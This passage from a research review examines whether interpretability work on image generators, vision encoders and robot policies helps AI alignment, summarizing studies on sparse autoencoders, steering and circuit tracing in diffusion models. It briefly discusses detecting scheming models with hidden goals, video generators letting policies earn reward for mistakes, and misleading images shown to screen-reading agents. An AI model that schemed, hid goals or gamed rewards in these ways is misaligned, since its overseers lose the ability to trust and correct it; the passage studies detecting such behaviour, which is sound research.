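Because the formula gives the exact answer, other researchers were able to train networks on it instead of on noisy targets. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* reports that this did not harm the networks' ability to produce new pictures and sometimes improved it, so noise in the targets is probably not what stops them from memorising.

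But Kamb and Ganguli predicted what the networks draw without explaining any particular hidden state. Two networks with quite different internals could fit the same formula equally well. Someone worried about scheming needs to understand the internals, and attempts to explain those have had less encouraging results.

Coordinate networks are the clearest example. *SplineCam* (2023), which draws the exact regions into which a network divides its input, used them partly because people can easily interpret the function the network is supposed to learn. Yet *Generalizable Implicit Neural Representations via Instance Pattern Composers* (2022) trained two such networks on one picture each and found that maps of their neurons' activity weren't easy to interpret. *Explaining the Implicit Neural Canvas* (2024) traced how much each neuron contributed to each pixel. In a network that stored a street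 video, some neurons followed colours and textures and others followed edges, but the representations were "quite distributed", even though the researchers knew the correct value of every pixel.

This may be because a network that only has to memorise one picture has little need for general concepts such as "wheel". In the 2022 experiments, neurons became easier to interpret when the networks shared a set of rules across many pictures. If that holds more widely, the networks with the best-known outputs are poor places to look for the reusable concepts that make language models hard to understand.

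The effect of an edit is also harder to measure in an image. In activation patching on a language model, the researcher can track the score of one word. The same kind of edit in an image autoencoder may change thousands of pixels slightly, and the researcher has to decide which changes count. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) lists this as one of the difficulties that generative networks add.

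Researchers can use a known output to measure how large an error is and to check whether a proposed explanation predicts it, but they still have to find the explanation some other way.

### Concepts without names

The commenter also argued that because people can read a language model's inputs and outputs so easily, they tend to look inside it for ideas they already have. For example, researchers have found the circuit in GPT-2 for identifying indirect objects, a task grammar books already had a name for. The circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Nobody looks for the circuit that identifies "frobnoloids", the commenter's invented word for a kind of thing that has no standard name but helps predict text. The commenter suspected that language models owe much of their ability to such concepts, and that researchers who come across one tend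 to blame their method or call the model's behaviour bizarre.

Fewer of the concepts in pictures have names than those in text. The commenter kept noticing abilities in a generator's output that they could not name. Painters, photographers and lighting experts have words for some of what is in a picture, but not all of it. Researchers working on images would therefore have to learn to handle concepts that have no names sooner than those working on text.

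This argument is attractive but dangerous, because researchers can use it to excuse any failure. A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary whether or not the network uses the entries. If a feature makes no sense, researchers can always say that it stands for something people have no word for.

Experiments could help distinguish a real concept that is hard to name from a product of the method. For example, a feature might respond to the rim of a glass, the skin of a grape and wet tarmac, but not to a mirror. Researchers could show several people twenty examples and ask each of them separately where the feature will be active in new pictures. If they agree and are right, they have learned the concept, even if none of them can name it. Researchers can then strengthen the feature, check whether the picture changes as those people expected, and compare the effect with that of a random direction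 of the same size. They can also retrain the dictionary from a different random start to see whether the feature reappears. A feature that passes these tests is a finding, while one that is missing from the second dictionary, or whose activity nobody can predict, is more likely to be a product of the method.

Joseph's 2024 follow-up post shows how easily a verbal description of a neuron can be wrong. A common shortcut for interpreting a neuron is to ask a vision-language model to describe the pictures that activate it. Her group showed GPT-4 pictures of frogs in which a neuron responded to the leaves, and GPT-4 kept answering that the neuron responded to the frogs. When they covered the frogs, GPT-4 often had too little context to answer. Leaves have an ordinary name, so a concept without one would presumably be even harder to identify.

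She also doubted that people should look only at the pictures that activate a neuron most. A neuron can respond weakly to one thing and strongly to another, and anyone who sees only the strongest examples will miss the weaker response. Some features may seem nameless only because researchers have sampled them badly.

### Whether language is the special case

Joseph agreed with the argument about names and extended it. She objected to treating other modalities as a minor extension of language and suggested that they might be the more general case, as abstract algebra is to school algebra. Human culture has already divided the world into words, so researchers who study language models start with much of the categorizing already done. A future AI might take in data for which people have few words, much as bees see ultraviolet light and turtles navigate by magnetic fields. Methods that depend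 on familiar concepts would then help little.

Her own software library gave a small example when it applied the logit lens to vision transformers, which are image classifiers built much like language models. One of them labelled children playing with a lion "abaya", a kind of robe, because it had only 1,000 categories to choose from. Researchers can compare a language model's hidden states against its vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, but Joseph and Nanda pointed out that images have no such standard list. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for yellow, a wing, a goldfinch, a bird or an animal.

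This supports studying perception, but not necessarily image generators. Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned pictures and encodes its prompts with CLIP, so human language shaped it from the start. DINO, a vision encoder trained without text, would be a purer test, and Joseph named it as an example. However, the convenient ways of labelling its features reintroduce language. In her follow-up, she described training a small network to convert DINO's vectors into CLIP's so that researchers can compare them with text, and warned that the results inherit CLIP's biases.

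Images and language may both be special cases. Images have peculiarities, such as the importance of neighbouring pixels, and people are unusually good at spotting patterns in them. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports that interpretability methods developed for image autoencoders fail on tables of data.

This ambition is also in tension with Joseph's decision to start with vision transformers, which she chose because they are so similar to language models that many existing techniques carry over. Some techniques still fail, because information in a language model flows only from earlier words to later ones, while in a vision transformer every image patch can draw on every other, and it can be unclear which way the information went. Joseph thought diffusion models would need a "larger conceptual leap", largely because they work by repeated denoising.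 She was right that they need some new methods. Feature visualisation generates an input that strongly activates a chosen feature, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) had to adapt it to the noise level and the compressed image before using it on diffusion models.

Vision transformers are easier to start with because they resemble language models, but that resemblance also limits what studying them can add to methods for language models. Researchers might learn something newer from diffusion models, though it could apply only to diffusion.

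### What success would look like

The decoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder would be a good subject for developing methods. It is small, is part of a real product, and runs only once per image, and researchers know what it should output. The commenter thought understanding it pretty well "would be a huge deal".

A convincing explanation of a decoder would let researchers predict, before running it, which details of an unfamiliar picture it will get wrong, such as the letters on a distant sign. They should also be able to replace parts of the decoder with simpler ones written from the explanation without losing much quality, as OpenAI's team did with the curve detectors. Greenblatt's measure, the share of the original training compute that an explanation recovers, would work here as well as it does for language models.

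Even that would complete only the first half of the argument. The methods would then have to work on a language model and outperform probes or prompting at something people care about, such as detecting deception. Even good science would not fulfil the commenter's hope if the methods explained only the decoder.

Failure on the decoder would also be informative. If several competent groups couldn't explain a small network whose correct output they know, that would be strong evidence that Google DeepMind's team was right to give up on full reverse-engineering. Getting that evidence would take far fewer resources than another attempt on a frontier model.

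## The case from agents that see and from fabricated images

Methods that explain an image decoder may not explain anything else, but two other arguments for studying image models and adapters would still hold. These networks are already part of systems that act, and people use image generators to hurt each other.

### A part of something that acts

The first argument goes like this:

1. Alignment concerns what a whole system does, and developers assemble such systems from several networks.
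2. In many current agents, a vision encoder and an adapter supply most of what the agent knows about its surroundings. In some, a diffusion model produces the movements or predicts their results.
3. Anyone who wants to explain or control what a system does has to understand the parts that shape its choices.

A network can therefore matter for alignment even if it pursues no goals when it runs alone. "Non-agentic" is a fair description of Stable Diffusion running on a laptop, but it may not describe a system that a developer builds around a similar network. The argument counts against premise 2 of the low-priority case, that a generator has nothing to plan for, when the network is a generator, and against premise 3, that an adapter only translates, when it is an adapter.

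The last step is too broad as it stands, because it would also apply to a scratched camera lens, which changes what a robot does but which alignment researchers needn't study. The argument therefore depends on how much of the agent's behavior is determined by the visual part and how much by a language model or planner.

### Agents that read the screen

A computer-use agent operates a computer much as a person would. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes one that receives a screenshot at every turn and responds with a mouse or keyboard action. It doesn't use the accessibility tree, the machine-readable list of buttons and text that screen readers rely on. To click, it names a point on a 1000 × 1000 grid, which software converts to the real screen of 1280 × 800 pixels, so (500, 250) becomes pixel (640, 200). The agent in *CUA-Gym* (2026) also works from raw screenshots, but it sometimes sends several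 actions in one turn before it sees a new screenshot.

In these agents, the encoder and adapter determine what information the language model gets about the screen, such as which file is highlighted or whether a button is greyed out. The language model then chooses what to do and where to click.

Kimi (2026), the brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, says its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 writes code, looks at a live screenshot of the result and revises the code. SemiAnalysis lists the model's vision encoder at only 401 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth of the total. An earlier model in the series offers some support for premise 3. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), fine-tuning on text alone was enough to activate visual reasoning and tool use, and adding visual examples designed by people made the model generalise worse. But before that fine-tuning, K2.5's language model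 had already trained on a constant mixture of text and images.

A vision adapter can matter when something goes wrong, even if it only translates. Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets small problems or unclear instructions. If such an agent deletes this year's invoices instead of last year's, it may have misread the date on the screen, or read it correctly and gone ahead anyway. The click looks the same in both cases. Google DeepMind's team wanted to use interpretability to tell a scheming model from a confused one, and for an agent that works from screenshots, that requires knowing what the adapter passed on. Someone can also show an agent an image meant to mislead it, so the visual part is a security concern too.

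### Robots that move by denoising

Robot makers often separate planning from movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two Google DeepMind models that divide the work this way. A vision-language model observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model carries out the steps by turning camera images and instructions into motor commands. If someone asks for the watering can to go in the green bin, the first model orders the steps and the second controls how the robot walks, reaches and grips. The planner is also supposed to stop the robot when a person comes too close, which it can do only if it detects the person in its camera images.

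Some robots use a diffusion model to generate their movements. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 combines a vision-language model that plans with a diffusion transformer that generates continuous movements. Another policy (a network that chooses a robot's actions), π0.5, works in a similar way. *RoboIRS* (2026) explains that π0.5's "action expert", an 18-layer transformer, starts with a noisy sequence of actions and removes the noise over several steps. Diffusion image generators make pictures by a similar procedure, but the action expert's output is a list of numbers that moves a robot's arm.

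### Video models that predict outcomes

*Cosmos Policy*, from NVIDIA and Stanford, gives a video generator a much larger role. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) starts with a diffusion model of 2 billion parameters that turns a picture and a description into a short video. The researchers left its architecture alone and inserted extra frames that aren't pictures. For a robot with three cameras the sequence has 11 frames:

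- a blank frame
- the robot's current joint positions and three camera images
- the next movements
- the predicted joint positions and three predicted camera images
- a value, which estimates how well the task will turn out

On the researchers' two-armed robot, two seconds of movement are 50 time steps of 14 joint angles, or 700 numbers. The researchers rescale these numbers to between −1 and 1 and copy them until they fill a frame. The model then denoises movements, predicted images and value the same way it denoises video.

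To plan, one copy of the model proposes several movements. A second copy, trained further on 648 recorded attempts, predicts the result of each proposal three times and rates each prediction five times. Software checks whether most of the 15 ratings indicate success or failure, then averages only the ratings in that majority. If nine ratings were 0.9 and six were 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.58, but the proposal would score 0.9. The robot carries out the highest-scoring proposal. On two difficult tasks, gathering sweets into a bowl and putting one in a ziploc bag, planning raised the average score by 12.5 points.

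Here the visual model proposes the movements, predicts their consequences and scores them. The only separate language network encodes the instruction, and the surrounding software picks the highest score. Premise 2 is therefore false of this system. The planning is modest, though. The search looks one set of movements ahead and takes about five seconds to choose them, and the goal is the one the researchers rewarded. Nothing in the results suggests that the model plans toward any other goal.

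Video generators can also shape another network's training. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a generator takes the first frames of a scene and a sequence of robot actions, then predicts the frames that follow and a reward. A separate policy learns from these simulated attempts. If the generator shows a gripper holding a cup that would really have slipped, the policy may earn reward for a mistake. That possibility gives people who worry about AI cheating for reward a reason to inspect the video generator.

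A robot may not use a prediction sensibly, even when the prediction is convincing. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) replaced a video model's hidden states with zeros or an average, one image location at a time, and measured how much the robot's action changed. It concludes that features good enough to reconstruct a scene may not present its structure in a form the action network can use.

### Changing robot policies from inside

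If these networks shape behaviour, researchers should be able to change what a robot does by changing their hidden states. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this on OpenVLA and π0-FAST, two policies that output movements as special tokens rather than by diffusion. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed vector to the hidden state when it is active, and they checked which vocabulary items each vector favoured. Many neurons still favoured groups of related words, although the policies had been trained to output only robot actions. The researchers then chose small groups of neurons associated with "slow", "fast", "low" or "up" and held their activity at a fixed level while the policy ran.

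In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved on average 28% further when the "fast" neurons were activated than when the "slow" ones were. On a real arm, π0-FAST carried a toy penguin lowest when the "low" neurons were activated. Activating the "high", "fast" or random neurons made little difference. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than activating the matching neurons. The real-arm speed test is weaker evidence, because the robot executed only the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done.

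Both sides can use this result. Häon and colleagues changed a robot's behaviour by intervening on neurons inside its model, but their method came from work on language models, and the neurons had kept their association with words. That should encourage someone who wants to study language models first and apply the lessons to robots later.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made a more drastic change. They recorded hidden states in π0.5's action expert during one task, then wrote them back into the expert, moment by moment, while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the recorded task's path. It completed the task it had been instructed to do only 2.6% of the time. Random changes of the same size didn't steer it towards the recorded task.

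The researchers repeated the experiment on a real robot arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. The arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, closing on empty air or on whatever block was there.

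The 99.6% is less surprising given that the researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network, which are the last two if the count starts at zero. The expert has probably finished most of its computation by then, so replaying those layers is close to replaying the movement itself. Without the recording, the real arm went to the object's new position, so the policy could evidently use visual input. The effect also varied between policies, with rates of 57.0% in GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% in SmolVLA, where 50% would mean that the actions resembled the recorded task no more often than the instructed one.

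Their tests with altered instructions are more useful for working out which part decides. Without an instruction, π0.5's success fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the scene left the goal unclear, and from 91.0% to 31.6% where the scene made it more obvious. When told *not* to do a task, the policy did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a probe on the late layers could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, so the information was available, but the policy made little use of it when the picture already suggested what to do.

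Grant and colleagues also edited the two parts of these policies separately. In four of the five policies, an edit to the vision-language side made the robot choose the right goal with no instruction. In SmolVLA, replacing the action expert's hidden states sent the arm to the wrong place, while replacing those on the vision-language side mostly made it stall. The vision-language side therefore seems to select the goal, as premise 3 suggests, but which goal it selects depends heavily on the image. Someone who studied such a robot only through text would miss much of what determines its behaviour.

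These experiments show that visual parts affect what agents do, which refutes the general claim that these parts only translate. None of the experiments looked for a hidden goal, so a defender of the low-priority view can still argue that scheming, if it occurs, will occur in the planner. That assumption is reasonable for robots with a separate planner, but not for a system like *Cosmos Policy*.

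### Fabricated images

The second argument for interpreting image generators applies even if no generator ever becomes part of an agent. People already use them to make sexual pictures of classmates and strangers without their consent, to impersonate trusted people in frauds, and to fabricate evidence of events that never happened. Researchers who can explain how a generator represents nudity, or a particular person's face, may be able to help developers restrict what it produces. Preventing such serious harm is worth some of their effort.

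This argument challenges premise 1, that the gravest risk comes from systems that pursue goals. It doesn't quite refute the premise, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can agree that fake nudes do real damage and still choose a different project.

The usual reply is that preventing this abuse is product safety, not alignment in the stricter sense, because the generator has no aim of its own to uncover. The company that sells it already has legal and commercial reasons to stop the abuse, and it can filter prompts and finished pictures without understanding the network. The argument for interpretability therefore needs evidence that internal methods add something.

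People who favour the work answer that the same laboratories and the same methods serve both purposes. For example, NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes Cosmos 3, a model in which one transformer reasons in text and guides a second one that makes images, video, audio and robot actions by denoising. After NVIDIA specialised it for a robot arm, it could still generate video. A company studying how such a model represents forbidden content would also be studying the network that moves the arm.

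*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) also applies a technique for steering text-to-video generators to robot policies built from video models. The researchers compared hidden states from normal runs with those from runs in which they had moved the camera, moved the gripper or added noise to the images. They then pushed the disturbed states back towards normal, adjusting the strength of the push as the model ran. This raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 46.0% to 59.3% with a moved camera and from 26.7% to 58.7% with noisy images, though a plain steering vector raised the latter further, to 67.3%. In another policy, LingBot-VA, neither method helped much and the plain vector often did harm. The researchers had predicted this because normal and disturbed hidden states were hard to tell apart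 in that model.

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used one procedure for both kinds of problem. They trained sparse autoencoders on vision-language models and looked for features that multimodal training had altered. Some of these features helped the models read text in images, which computer-use agents do constantly. Others were active on unsafe requests, and removing them cut the success rate of attacks by 24% without affecting answers to ordinary questions about pictures.

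If one project can serve both purposes, premise 4 loses some of its force, because researchers, who are scarce, no longer have to choose between them. But the two problems differ even if they share a method. Someone removing nudity from a generator knows what to look for and can check the pictures afterwards, while someone looking for a hidden goal may not know what it is or which behaviour would reveal it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. The counter-reply would be much stronger if a laboratory took a method that had restricted an image generator and used it to find a goal that someone else had deliberately hidden in an agent.

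## Whether methods made for language models work on image generators

Even the commenter who compared interpretability to nuclear fusion thought it worth checking whether methods made for language models are harder to apply elsewhere. Since 2024, several groups have in effect done this by trying such methods on image generators. They first tried sparse autoencoders and later circuit tracing, which follows how features in earlier layers cause features in later ones.

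### What is different about a diffusion model

Because a diffusion model reuses the same layers at every denoising step, a direction that represents "stripes" near the end of a run may represent something else at the start. A dictionary of features that fits one noise level may therefore not fit another.

A diffusion model's hidden states form a grid, and a feature has a value at every position. Researchers can draw those values as a map over the picture to see whether a "dog" feature covers the dog. They can also strengthen the feature in only one corner of the picture.

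An edited picture has no single score to track, so researchers use other networks to estimate how much it changed and how well it matches a description, or they ask people to look at it.

### The first dictionaries

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) largely avoided the problem of time by choosing SDXL Turbo, a generator that can make a picture in a single denoising step. Eleven of its transformer blocks receive information from the prompt. The researchers picked the four that affected the picture most, ran 1.5 million prompts, and recorded what each block added to the hidden state at each of 16 × 16 positions. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these additions. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, of which 160 were active at any one position.

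These dictionaries worked at noise levels they had not been trained on. They reconstructed hidden states well when SDXL Turbo took four steps, and when SDXL, the slower model Turbo derives from, took 20. The four blocks seemed to have different roles. Features in one mostly affected composition, those in another added local detail, and those in a third set colour and style. The fourth block's role remained unclear.

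To test the features by intervention, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same words with "bunny" instead of "pig". They found the features that differed most between the two animals, then regenerated one picture while subtracting that animal's features and adding the other's. A good method should make the picture match the other prompt while changing little else. The features did this better than individual neurons or a plain steering vector for eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object could reappear elsewhere in the picture.

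The steering vector was still a strong competitor, and Surkov and colleagues called it "highly effective". Transferring more features brought their results closer to the steering vector's, as expected, because all the active features added together roughly equal the original hidden state. The dictionary has the advantage of letting researchers transfer only part of the difference. This also makes it attractive for blocking one kind of content while leaving the rest alone, which *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) aims to do.

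They did need one new trick for SDXL. Like many generators, it runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

guided prediction = p₀ + w(p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ is the prediction with the prompt, p₀ is the prediction without it, and w is the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose an edit shifts a prediction by δ. If researchers make the same edit in both runs, the difference p₁ − p₀ stays the same and the guided prediction shifts by only δ. If they add the feature in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the other, the guided prediction shifts by (2w − 1)δ, which is 14δ at the common setting w = 7.5. Surkov and colleagues therefore used the second approach. Someone who copied the language-model method unchanged might wrongly conclude that a feature had little effect.

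### When the layout settles

A one-step generator can't show how a picture develops over many steps. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) therefore studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They trained separate autoencoders at the start, middle and end of the run for each of three blocks in and around the narrowest part of the model's U-Net.

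They also used image-recognition software to label features, instead of asking a language model to describe example pictures. The software outlined the objects in pictures from 40,000 prompts. A feature received the label "dog" if the area where it was active overlapped enough with the outlines of dogs.

The researchers then used these labels to predict where each object in a prompt would appear. They scored each prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted and actual regions by the total area the two regions covered. The average score was about 0.26 during the first pass, before the model had removed any noise. Two regions of equal size with that score would share about 41% of their area. At that point, the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable. The predictions had mostly stopped improving by the middle of the run.

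The prediction test shows that the hidden states contain a rough layout, though an ordinary probe might have found it too. To test whether they could change the layout, the researchers tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture. This worked early in the run but failed from the middle onwards. They also strengthened features across the whole picture, using features for a cartoon look, a beach and paintings. Early on, this rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. In the middle of the run it changed the style but not the layout, and at the end it changed only fine texture.

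The successful early edits are better evidence than the failed late ones. A late edit might fail because the layout has settled, or because the U-Net's skip connections carry the information around the edited block. Tinaz and colleagues suspected that these connections were why they needed very strong edits even at the start.

### Following one feature through the run

With separate dictionaries for early and late steps, researchers can't easily follow a feature over time, because a feature in one dictionary has no fixed match in the other. *TIDE* used one dictionary for all steps and gave its encoder the noise level as an extra input. Yeung and colleagues, who studied the narrowest part of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net, instead trained their dictionary on the parts of each hidden state that they couldn't predict from the previous one.

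Suppose stripes appear at the third of six recorded moments and then stay, so their strength in the hidden states is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Always predicting no change gives errors of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which show when the stripes appeared. The real predictions were more complicated, and they explained about two thirds of the variance in the later hidden states. When Yeung and colleagues trained a dictionary on the prediction errors, 64% of its features acted mainly at one moment, compared with 4% when they trained on the raw sequence.

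They tested the dictionary by changing the prompt at one of four known moments during a run, for example from a cat to a tiger. A classifier then had to identify the moment from how the features had changed. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Dictionary | Correct |
|---|---|
| One for the whole run, trained on raw hidden states | 31% |
| One shared by all steps | 35% |
| One for the whole run, trained on prediction errors | 45% |
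| A separate one for each step, trained on prediction errors | 63% |

The separate dictionaries did best because each of their features belongs to a single step, so knowing which features changed is enough to identify the time. But they can't be used to track how one feature develops across steps. With the new dictionary, the researchers could also identify the time without a classifier. They took the five features that had changed most, looked up when each one normally acts, and got the right time in 60% of cases.

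The new dictionary explained only 47% of the variance in the hidden states themselves, compared with 58% for the one trained on the raw sequence, and it gave no clear advantage in steering. It is therefore useful for finding out when something happens, but not clearly useful for controlling the picture.

Yeung and colleagues repeated the timing test on a diffusion transformer, DiT-XL/2, comparing their dictionary with one built like TIDE's. With the five most informative features, their dictionary was right 62% of the time and the TIDE-style dictionary 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. But early switches change more of the picture, and when the researchers removed the overall size of the change as a clue, the two dictionaries did equally well on this test.

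### Choosing a feature by description

Anyone using a dictionary faces the practical problem of finding the right feature among thousands. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on this in *D-Scope*, using two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders, covering five layers, three types of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the hidden states.

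For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches on which it was most active, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a network that places pictures and text in the same vector space, turned every patch into a vector. A weighted average of these vectors, vᵢ, then served as the description of feature i. When someone asks for a red dress, the system picks the feature with the largest value of

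(t("red dress") − t("dress")) · vᵢ

where t is SigLIP 2's vector for a piece of text, and the difference is scaled to length one. Without the subtraction, the search might find a feature for dresses instead of one for red.

The researchers added the chosen feature to the hidden states wherever the dress appeared, at every denoising step. They did this for 1,000 edits using autoencoders from the middle layers, and measured how much better the edited region matched the request. They compared the results with those of a steering vector, which they made by generating a second picture with the requested property and taking the difference between the two pictures' hidden states. With the best autoencoder, a single feature achieved 86% of the steering vector's improvement on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro. Without retraining, the autoencoders also worked on the slower model behind SANA-Sprint, where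 the best again reached 86%.

This is impressive for one feature out of thousands, chosen without generating the second picture. But the simpler method did better whenever that picture was available. SigLIP 2 was also used both to choose the features and to score the results, which may have favoured the features. The features weren't reliably more precise either, since they disturbed the rest of the picture more than the steering vector did on both SANA models, and less on Nitro.

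### Tracing circuits in FLUX

A sparse autoencoder can show that a "red" feature is active on a stop sign, but not what activated it. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tried to find such causes by adapting circuit tracing to FLUX.1 schnell, a version of FLUX that makes a picture in four steps. Its first 19 blocks have separate weights for text and image tokens, and the next 38 process them together.

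The method replaces parts of the network with readable substitutes and makes everything between them linear:

1. **Train the transcoders.** Each block contains feed-forward layers, which process every position separately. The researchers trained a transcoder to reproduce each one, with 49,152 features to draw on. They covered text and image in the first 16 blocks, which took 32 transcoders.
2. **Choose something to explain.** This is one feature at one position and one denoising step, such as "red" on a patch of the stop sign.
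3. **Freeze the rest.** The model runs once on the prompt. The researchers store its attention weights and the scaling factors that normalise its hidden states, and hold both fixed. They also store the errors the transcoders make on this prompt and add them back, so the output doesn't change.
4. **Calculate the contributions.** With everything else frozen, the input to the chosen feature is a constant plus a sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors and the original text and image vectors.
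5. **Work backwards.** The researchers repeat the calculation for the most influential earlier features, up to 1,000 times. This takes about 40 minutes on one H100 chip.
6. **Simplify the graph.** They merge copies of the same feature at different positions and remove weak links. For image features, this reduces a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to 310.

In step 4, an earlier feature contributes

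z · (u · g)

where z is how active it is, u is the direction it writes, and g is the direction to which the chosen feature responds, traced back through the frozen layers. Suppose a "stop sign" feature has z = 6 and u · g = 0.5, while a "white" feature has z = 4 and u · g = −0.25. They contribute +3 and −1 to "red", so the association with stop signs outweighs the request for white. Attention mixes text and image, so the same formula covers links from words to parts of the picture.

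The transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs at least as well as comparable sparse autoencoders. Like TIDE's autoencoder, they received the noise level as an extra input. When Mazur and colleagues retrained some without it, the image transcoders did about equally well, but the text transcoders got much worse, with either twice the error or several times as many active features. This is surprising, because the image is what visibly changes during a run. The result suggests that researchers should test whether a part of the network needs a method that uses the noise level before building one.

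### What the graphs explained about errors

The graphs confirmed what Tinaz and colleagues had found about timing. For 20 image features, text accounted for 90% of total contributions at the first step and 5% at the fourth. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures. Suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

FLUX often draws a stop sign red when the prompt asks for white. In the graph for "red", features on the words "stop sign" outweighed those for white. Suppressing the red feature alone fixed fewer than half of the pictures. Suppressing it together with three associated text features from the graph fixed at least 26 of 30 pictures for each of three prompts.

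Suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one, no matter which features they are, so the researchers compared several ways of choosing the other three. They used eight prompts and 30 pictures per prompt. An annotator judged the results without knowing which method produced them.

| Choice of the other three features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
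| None, only the red feature | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

For the requested colour, the graph's lead over features that tend to be active together with "red" is not statistically significant. The graph destroyed fewer objects, though the gap was smaller when a vision-language model judged the same pictures. Its advantage was much clearer on FLUX.1 dev, a slower version of the model, where it corrected 82% of the wrongly red objects and destroyed 7%, compared with 63% and 31% for the simpler method. It also did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but it destroyed a third of the objects.

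The graphs were less useful for other errors. When a prompt asked for a red apple and a blue cup, the graph for "blue" contained a few weak red features. In a larger test on such two-colour prompts, amplifying these features turned the blue object red in 25% of pictures, but more often turned the surroundings red. For prompts asking for five objects, the text features for "five" were mixed with those for neighbouring numbers. Amplifying "five" raised the average count from 5.3 to 6.4 and amplifying "three" lowered it to 4.3, so the model seems to represent more and fewer objects without representing five precisely.

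Negation was the clearest failure. When the prompt was "a room without a cat", text features for emptiness were active, but FLUX usually drew the cat anyway. Amplifying those features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 9% to 12.5%, while suppressing the cat features removed the cat every time. Mazur and colleagues concluded that the text side represents the absence correctly but that this information doesn't reach the image. They did not find where it gets lost.

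### How faithful the graphs are

A graph could be consistent with the frozen copy and still misrepresent the real model. To check, the researchers switched off the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, one at a time, in the original FLUX and measured how much the other features changed. They then compared the ranking of these effects with the ranking the graph predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. Earlier work on a language model had reported 0.72 in a similar test, so by this measure the method worked nearly as well for image features.

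The graphs are also incomplete. Earlier features account for 84% of the input to a typical text feature but only 46% for a typical image feature, where errors make up another 30%. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph shows what attention carries between positions but not why the model attends there. Circuit tracing in language models has the same limitation. The graphs leave out the last three of the 19 separate blocks and all 38 joint ones, although an intervention's effects must pass through these blocks to reach the picture.

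The examples came from a search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. Mazur and colleagues kept a graph if it suggested something they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. The interventions are therefore fair tests, but they don't show how often a randomly chosen error would have a readable explanation.

### Trouble with the features

Sparse methods assume that a few features are enough to describe each hidden state. Joseph's group trained autoencoders on vision transformers using Prisma, the software library she introduced in 2024, and found that good dictionaries for these models can need far more active features than those for language models. The group studied networks that interpret images rather than generate them, but results from the image generator FLUX give some reason to expect the same. Its image transcoders used 82 to 605 features per position and still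 missed 4% to 30% of the variance, while its text transcoders missed about 1% at most. An explanation with hundreds of parts for every patch is hard for a person to read.

Dictionaries also depend on how researchers train them. One of Xu and colleagues' autoencoders reconstructed 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features, so a dictionary can have nearly perfect reconstruction and still offer very few features to inspect. Subtracting the average hidden state before training usually brought more features into use. Xu and colleagues varied the training recipe rather than the random starting point, and Yeung and colleagues trained each of their variants only once, so neither study shows which features would reappear if someone repeated the training unchanged.

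Judging pictures adds another source of error, because the result can depend on who or what judges them. In one of the FLUX experiments, Mazur and colleagues suppressed features for things associated with baseball, such as gloves and batters, while FLUX generated a baseball bat. Human annotators said that in 87.5% of the pictures, the object kept a bat's shape but was no longer recognisable as one. The figure was only 37.5% when a vision-language model classified the pictures, because it still labelled many of the plain sticks as bats. The annotators and the model agreed much better on most other tests.

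### Which methods carried over

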